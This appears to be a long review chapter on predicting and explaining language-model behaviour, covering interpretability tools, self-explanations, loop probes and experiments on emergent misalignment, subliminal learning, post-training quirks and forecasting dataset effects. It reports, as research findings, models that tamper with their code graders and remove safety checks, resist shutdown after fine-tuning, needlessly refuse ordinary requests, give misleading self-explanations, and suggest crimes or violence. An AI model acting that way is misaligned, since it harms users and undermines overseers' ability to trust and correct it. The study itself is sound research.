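Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a much larger counterfactual test on language models. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

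The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity. One tool lists the concepts active at chosen points in the text, another describes the activity in words, and the third answers questions about it.

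None of the tools helped Opus predict which edits mattered. Given one edit that mattered and one that didn't, the tools changed the chance that Opus would rate the first as more likely to matter by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across all settings, which is indistinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activity in words explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This may explain why similar tools have worked well in audits of models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide a quirk. A hidden quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of Gemma's error was visible in the prompt.

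The test excluded tools that alter a model's activity, such as the patching used to find arithmetic circuits, because using them comes close to running the experiment itself. Anyone who can query the model is better off running the experiment anyway, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost $1 to $2. But an experiment tests only what someone thought to test, and the agent knew what to test because it had already seen Gemma make the mistake.

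### Language models that explain themselves

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its internal steps, but an inaccurate account of the mechanism might still help people predict a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second case that differed from the first in at most two features.

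They measured the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 75 to 81 per cent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 24 per cent. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The gain was largest for diabetes cases (43 per cent on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

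Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

Much of the benefit of explanations seems to have little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across the five model families, the replacements kept roughly nine tenths of the gain. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

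Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. This brought a small model roughly level with Opus 4.8, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well, so they found no advantage in having a model predict its own answers. Training models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

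In both studies, the predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

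Language models gained much more from the explanations, about 15 points for a strong predictor and 30 for a weak one. But their predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to how much people would gain. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Even so, users who become more confident but no more accurate are probably less likely to check a wrong answer.

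### A dangerous rule about asthma

People have caught at least one serious error by reading a model's rules before the error could hurt anyone. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes the case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A team in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of complications and could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods the team tried. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules would have sent home patients who also had asthma.

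Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed complications. The rule therefore described the records correctly, but using it to decide treatment would have put these patients in serious danger. Testing on more records from the same hospital wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had also received intensive care. Doctors noticed it because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to see that it was wrong.

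Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern as the readable rule. This is plausible, since asthma was associated with good outcomes in the data. But the rule doesn't prove it, because two models can fit the same data in different ways.

### Equally accurate models that work differently

Noisy data usually allow many models that are about equally accurate but differ considerably inside. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Alzheimer's networks, whose visual explanations changed with their random starting weights, may be an example.

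Suppose that in every vertebra scan used for training, L1 is both the first vertebra below the ribs and the one just above the kidneys. One network might learn to identify L1 by the ribs and another by the kidneys, and both would score perfectly on similar scans. They would give different answers for a patient whose kidneys sit unusually low. Someone using an explanation of the first network would correctly predict that it gets this patient right, but would be wrong to predict the same of the second.

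The same risk arises whenever a developer retrains a model, even on the same data. How often the mechanism changes will depend on the task. Most of Nguyen's multiplication networks learned the same mechanism, but their task has an exact rule to find. If a network relies on shortcuts, an investigator should recheck an old explanation after each retraining.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are readable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A complex model can have many plausible explanations, and people may pick the one they like. In a readable model, the explanation is the computation. Rudin also calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth. The Rashomon effect gives this some support, because if many different models fit the data equally well,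 one of them may be readable.

Hase and Bansal's study offers a small test of how much accuracy is lost by making a model more readable. Their Prototype method, adapted from an image classifier that Rudin helped to develop, replaces the last step of a network with a comparison to known examples. Its accuracy was 80.6 per cent on film reviews, against 80.9 for the ordinary network, and 81.9 per cent on the census data, against 83.5. These losses are small, but the model is only partly readable, because a neural network still determines which examples count as similar.

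Elton agrees that nobody has established the trade-off rigorously, but says that in many fields the best systems are all deep networks. Attempts to compress them into simple models of equal accuracy usually fail on images and language. BagNet came within a few points of a standard image network of its time, and researchers still build classifiers of this general kind, such as the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose maps change as they should when its weights are randomised. But on open-ended language tasks, no readable model performs nearly as well as the chatbots people use.

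Rudin's advice therefore seems right for data like the Pittsburgh records, where spotting the asthma rule may justify a small loss of accuracy. Nautilus also describes an insurance company that made a similar choice, preferring a less accurate model that its staff could understand. But for images and language, following the advice would often mean giving up the task.

### Warnings while the model is running

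When neither a readable model nor a good explanation is available, a system can still warn its users when errors are likely. Elton's "warning light" would come on when an input lies outside the training distribution. This would work almost perfectly for the averager from the parabola example, because its large errors all occur outside the range of its samples.

A warning light would work less well for errors on familiar inputs. When GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", the cipher was the most common one on the internet and the sentence was nearly ordinary. A light sensitive enough to come on for that sentence would also come on for many others that GPT-4 handles correctly.

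Another approach is to watch for signs of a particular failure while the model is writing. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into an alarm score. They set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of healthy responses would trigger the alarm.

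Researchers usually score such alarms by how well they separate failed responses from normal ones. A rule that raises the alarm when a response reaches the length limit scored almost perfectly, although by then the loop had used up all the remaining space. De Negri and colleagues therefore measured when the first alarm came. The table shows their results for the simplest probes, which eventually detected nearly every loop.

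| Model | First alarm came before the loop (%) | Same figure for random alarms (%) | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66 | 25 | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 34 | 137 tokens before the loop |
| Mistral 7B | 26 | 17 | 108 tokens after it began |

For Apertus and Llama, the probes often gave enough notice to stop the response or start again. But loops are rare, so false alarms outnumber useful warnings. In the Apertus test, 116 of roughly 3,650 responses looped. The probe flagged about 76 of these in time, but it also raised about 200 false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

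The probes also depended on their training data. On prompts from two new sources, the share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20 per cent for Llama and 12 per cent for Mistral. Because a probe learns from labelled examples of a failure, it can warn only of kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

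## Experiments that change the training data

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished networks, and much of it is correlational. To test causes directly, researchers can change the data, train again and compare the two models. If nothing else differs, the data caused the change in behaviour. Some of these experiments have had strange results, such as models that recommend crimes after training on faulty code. The experiments are good evidence about causes, but many use data that no developer would choose, so they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

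### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

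Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it for teaching purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned. The teaching version is the more informative control because its answers contain exactly the same flaws. The flaws alone can't explain the effect, so it must matter whether the user wanted them. "Put flaws in code" and "harm the user" both describe the original examples, but only the second also applies to a question about money, and that description doesn't fit the teaching examples. This is roughly Betley and colleagues' interpretation, though researchers still dispute the mechanism.

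The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated good and bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on bad advice in any of these areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously absurd advice, and it is harder to spot by skimming the data.

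Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in a few areas, it became misaligned in many of the tests. So a model can become misaligned without imitating text written by a misbehaving model. In one case, further training on only about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

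### Old bird names and lost cities

Narrow training data can have broad effects even when the data is harmless. In a later study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers called this *weird generalisation*.

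*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to answer numbers with place names, such as "Danzig" for 91. Danzig is the German name of the Polish city of Gdańsk. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the history of the imperial and Nazi eras without being asked.

Both results make some sense in hindsight. A model that uses old names only for birds would do as well on the bird data as one that always writes as if it were 1850, just as the averager and the parabola both passed a test between −2 and 2. The outcome therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, where old names appear mostly in old books. Although this explains why the odd behaviour was possible, it doesn't let us predict when such behaviour will occur, because the explanation would have seemed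 just as convincing if the model had used old-fashioned language only for birds.

### How often the effect replicates

Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They compared its completions with those of a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour somewhat worse.

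The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run but not the other, although the runs differed only in random seed. The remaining models showed no significant effect. Reckless medical advice, by contrast, affected all 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it. This is less surprising, because many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which are much closer to medicine than to code.

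The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of questions. In Betley and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison in late 2026, fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each kind of behaviour they calculated

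Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A model that goes from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two extreme results, from Ministral and the Qwen model, are hard to interpret. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left many of its layers partly untouched. The model may be robust, or the method may have changed too little of it. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset gave an average score of zero across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, though it did increase discrimination.

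Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, while Domingues and colleagues later found no clear relationship with size. These findings are compatible because the correlation came mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

The amount of training also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps with no significant misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early usually avoids misalignment. But *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that when training updates the whole model, ordinary changes to the training settings can't generally limit how far a behaviour spreads without also limiting how well the model learns it.

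The same fine-tuning can even have opposite effects at different stages of pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied identical insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The fine-tuning data alone is therefore not enough to predict its effect, although *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the starting model's internal numbers reveal a good deal about where misalignment will appear.

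### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data sometimes does not help to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the resulting examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*, and call the model that writes the data the teacher and the copy the student.

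Misalignment also passed through numbers. This time the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. A student trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The rate was below 1 per cent when the teacher had been trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. When the misaligned teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless, the student's rate was about 8 per cent.

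Three methods failed to reliably find a hidden reference to owls in the numbers: human inspection of the most frequent outputs, a language model acting as judge, and a test that placed the data in a model's prompt. The strongest evidence against such a reference is that the effect mostly disappears when teacher and student are different models, because a different model should be able to pick up a real reference too. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which influenced each other and reportedly started from the same weights.

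A toy network shows why shared weights matter. Suppose a single weight w determines both an owl score, 3w, and a number output, 2w, and that teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its w to 1.1, so its owl score rises from 3 to 3.3 and its number output from 2 to 2.2. The student is trained only to match the number output, which requires raising its own w to 1.1, so its owl score also rises to 3.3. If the student's number output depended on a different weight, it could match the teacher's numbers without changing its owl score.

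Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both networks start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever, satisfies

Δθ(student) · Δθ(teacher) ≥ 0.

The overall change to the student's weights never points against the change to the teacher's weights, and almost always points partly in the same direction. Lists of numbers and questions about owls can be similar as measured by Domingos's path kernel, even though a reader would see nothing in common between them.

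The theorem covers one small training step, but real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't predict which traits will transfer. In open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, preferences for some animals transferred and others did not, for unknown reasons. Developers routinely train models on text that earlier versions wrote, so the conditions for the effect are common, though its size in practice is unknown.

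### Pretraining on text about AI

Researchers can repeat fine-tuning experiments many times, but pretraining costs so much more that few have been able to change one ingredient of a whole pretraining dataset. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether training on so much text about AI behaving badly, from science fiction to AI safety research, makes a model behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well when faced with high-stakes choices.

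In each test question, the researchers described a situation to the model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions had matching synthetic documents. The others came from textbook material that the researchers had kept out of the synthetic text.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other questions (%) |
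|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is large, and the similar drop on the other questions shows that the model didn't just memorise answers to particular scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding text about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points, and made no difference on the other questions. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent may reflect near-random choice more than a preference for misconduct. Removing text about AI provides stronger evidence of harm, since it lowered the rate on both sets of questions.

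All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, the reverse of what one would expect from its pretraining results. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, but this is a guess they made after seeing the results.

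Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The error estimates come from varying the wording of the questions, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Choosing between two written options is also very different from taking actions.

### Data that nobody designed to mislead

In all these experiments, researchers built the data to produce an effect or to test for one. Data that people wrote for other reasons seems less dangerous. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code with real security flaws, on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and on other flawed material. As long as the models remained coherent, fewer than 1 per cent of their answers were misaligned. But a version of GPT-4o without safety training started with a misalignment score of 7 per cent, and even harmless human data raised the score, in some cases to three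 times that level.

Cheating during training is a more realistic cause of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests that graded its code, which it did about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment, but that test missed two changes. Compared with a model trained under a stricter grader, it more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

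Ordinary post-training data can cause odd behaviour even when it contains no cheating or bad advice. As Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training*, developers assemble this data from separate batches, or chunks, each meant to teach one thing, such as coding or refusing dangerous requests. Each batch also has accidental features, such as a favourite phrase or a particular layout. If a feature occurs mostly in one batch, the model may treat it as a signal for that batch's behaviour. This is a kind of shortcut, but the correct behaviour can be less clearly defined than the label for a picture of a cat, because the data may never specify exactly when a model should contradict a user.

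### A model that rejects true sums

When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that the equation was wrong, then gave the very same equation as the correction. The model plainly had the right sum available, but it rejected the equation because the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

Haiku rejected most small sums in this form, but tended to accept those where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. The researchers also tried many wordings of one sum, 20 times each. Some of these wordings are shown below.

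| Question | Wrongly answered "no" (%) |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Is two+5=7? | 65 |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20 |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0 |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0 |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0 |

Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wording. For example, Haiku fails every time with the word "correct" but never with "true". Anyone who has the table can predict Haiku's answer to most of these questions almost perfectly, but nobody could have written the table in advance. The failures are presumably caused by examples that taught the model to push back against false claims, but this is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish its post-training data.

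### Searching leading models for misplaced behaviour

To find more such failures, Murray and colleagues built an automated search. It starts from a written description of one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model then writes prompts that combine up to five features from a long list, such as being in Russian or restricting the format of the answer. The target model responds, and a judge model scores how badly each response fails. The next round favours the features that appeared in the worst cases.

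The search found that GPT-5.1 responded to a few sentences of the form "If it's sunny, go for a walk" with a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary coding request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey.

The table shows what percentage of the 75 prompts from each search produced a failure. "Analysis" means concentrating on a task and ignoring things such as a user's distress.

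| Model | Needless refusal | Wrongful contradiction | Analysis | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

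The 100 per cent for Sonnet's refusals means that the search ended with 75 prompts that all produced needless refusals, after discarding a great many that did not. The table doesn't show how often a typical user would meet these failures. A low figure could also mean that the search worked badly for that behaviour. The results do show that such failures exist in models from every developer tested, and that they can differ greatly between models from the same developer, as Sonnet's and Opus's refusals do.

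The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They rewrote the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Outside mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

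### Tracing failures to batches of data

Finding the cause of a failure requires the training data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute with about 940,000 published examples in its first stage of post-training. Their tracing method starts with what is wrong with a bad response, such as unrequested code, and finds the 1,000 closest matches among descriptions of the training responses. It then counts which features the prompts for those responses share, and checks which of these also appear in the prompt that caused the failure.

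Tülu 3 sometimes produced code when a prompt used formal language. In a trace of this behaviour to the training data, elaborate vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that the Allen Institute had made other companies' models. Only 220 training examples, about one in 4,300, teach the model who made it, but they were apparently enough for it to link any question about a model's maker to the Allen Institute.

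Such connections can distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics data. Many of the dataset's answers use a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to new problems without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50 per cent more often, made up the package's output and got more answers wrong.

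Another experiment put 1,500 logic questions into the layout of a dataset that calls for one-word answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70 per cent less on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, which has different training data, hardly changed, so it is much less likely that the new layout was simply harder to understand.

### Removing and adding examples

A trace alone shows only that a feature and a behaviour occur together in the data. For two behaviours, Murray and colleagues also retrained the model on altered data. In the simpler case, Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as do more than 100,000 training examples. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the training answers, the model never used it. When they kept it in only some answers, the model used it more often the larger the share of answers that contained it.

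The other case resembles Haiku's rejection of true sums. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the 250 examples, or adding examples that accepted true claims, made this error less common. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims.

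These retraining experiments are the best evidence that accidental patterns in ordinary data cause failures, because the error changed when the researchers changed the suspected examples. They also show why reading one batch of examples isn't enough. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to question what users tell it. Removing the whole set made the model deny true claims less often, even when the researchers kept the examples about inventions. The error therefore depended on both groups, and someone who read only one of them would have found only sensible corrections of false statements.

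Later training makes the outcome even harder to predict. After learning from these examples, Tülu 3 went through two more stages, one using comparisons between answers and one using problems with checkable solutions. Murray and colleagues measured several accidental habits after each stage. Some grew stronger and others weakened, but they generally did not disappear. The habits also persisted in versions of the model with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers looked for a simple way to predict which habits the later stages would strengthen, but did not find one.

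## Predicting a dataset's side effects before training

Researchers can usually find an explanation for a side effect after it appears. With the old bird names, the same explanation would have fit other outcomes equally well. Forecasting is a harder test because the forecaster must commit to an answer before anyone trains the model. During 2026, several groups tested forecasts made by people, by language models and by calculations on a model's internal numbers. The forecasts were moderately good at predicting whether or where an already named effect would appear. Working out from the data what the effect would be was much harder.

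### Twenty-one researchers read the data

Ye and colleagues ran the main test of whether people can foresee a dataset's side effects. They used automated search and filtering to collect 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but make a model behave in a way readers wouldn't expect. Most datasets have about 150 questions and answers, and each targets one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

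Ye and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them at PhD level. Each participant read nine datasets and picked, from the list of eight behaviours, the one they expected training to produce. Participants first saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest. One dataset was an attention check whose examples openly displayed the behaviour. The results exclude the four participants who got it wrong.

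The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86 per cent of the time on the same datasets.

The researchers seem to have tried. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and opened further examples in 35 per cent of cases. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they knew the answer, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

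### Why a random guess is right half the time

A random guess in this study is right 50 per cent of the time, because on average about four of the eight options counted as correct. Ye and colleagues had planned to accept only the target behaviour for each dataset, which would have put chance at 12.5 per cent. Afterwards they found that many datasets produce several of the eight behaviours at once, so a researcher could have named a real effect and been marked wrong. They therefore trained the same small model twice more on each dataset and accepted any behaviour that appeared both times, as well as the target.

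The table gives both scorings. The last row is for someone who answers "resists shutdown" every time without reading anything.

| Forecaster | Any behaviour the data produces (% right) | Target behaviour only (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 57 |
| Researchers | 63 | 21 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 12.5 |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67 | 12.5 |

Always answering "resists shutdown" scores higher than the researchers under the generous scoring because 43 of the 64 datasets made the trained model resist shutdown. That answer also accounts for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol gave 192 answers, three per dataset, and 110 of them named the target. Of the other 82, 64 were "resists shutdown", and 44 of those earned credit, as did 12 of the remaining 18. The researchers gave 70 answers that missed the target but earned credit, and these were spread over seven behaviours.

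Ye and colleagues suspect that the shutdown result comes mostly from fine-tuning itself, not from what the datasets contain. Before fine-tuning, the small model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Fine-tuning made it more willing to answer, and some of those answers counted as resistance. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol got much of its extra credit for an effect that nearly any fine-tuning might have had.

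The stricter scoring is therefore the better way to compare the model with the researchers, and under it the model was right nearly three times as often as they were. The researchers beat chance by 8 points under the strict scoring and by 13 under the generous one, plus or minus about 7 points in each case. They probably did a little better than guessing, but not enough for a developer to rely on their predictions.

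These figures don't show how well people would do with ordinary training data. Ye and colleagues built their collection to mislead readers, then picked the 64 datasets to range from easy to hard. The researchers were 22 points above chance on the third of the datasets that looked least natural, but only 7 points above on the third that looked most natural. A developer could also spend days on a dataset instead of minutes, but wouldn't have a list of eight behaviours that included the right answer.

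No reader could score 100 per cent, because some of the effects are unstable. When Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66 per cent produced their target behaviour again under a strict criterion. Most of those that failed had weak effects originally.

Still, most of the effects aren't specific to one small model. Ye and colleagues trained five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets, and in 72 per cent of cases the effect appeared in all five. The figure was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect three language models had all correctly predicted, and 53 per cent for those that all three had missed. The effects that were hardest to predict were thus the least general, but more than half of them still appeared in every model tested, so it is reasonable to look for the causes of these effects in the data.

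### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* addresses the narrower problem of predicting which questions will get the worst answers after a model is fine-tuned on a dataset known to make it misaligned. Its forecast uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

The first step is to run that model on every question in the training data and record its internal numbers in one of the middle layers, at the last token of the question. Averaging these lists of numbers gives a single list c, the centre of the training data. The next step is to run the same model on a new question, record its list h at the same place, and calculate

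distance = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| |c|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists drawn as arrows, so it depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths. For example, suppose each list has two numbers instead of thousands, and c is (3, 4). If a question has h = (4, 3), the product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If a question has h = (4, −3), the product is 0 and the distance is 1.

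The researchers then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and asked them 822 real user questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). The researchers sorted the questions by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every increase in distance. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

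This is close to what we would expect from the direct-fit theory, with nearness measured almost entirely in advance. The exception is the choice of layer, since the headline figure comes from the layer with the best correlation, which nobody could have known beforehand. But the pattern held across many layers, so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

The correlation is much less useful for a single question, because averaging 20 scores cancels most of the variation between individual questions. If that variation is independent between questions, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 corresponds to about −0.23 across single questions. Someone could forecast which kinds of question will go wrong most often, but could not confidently predict whether a particular question will.

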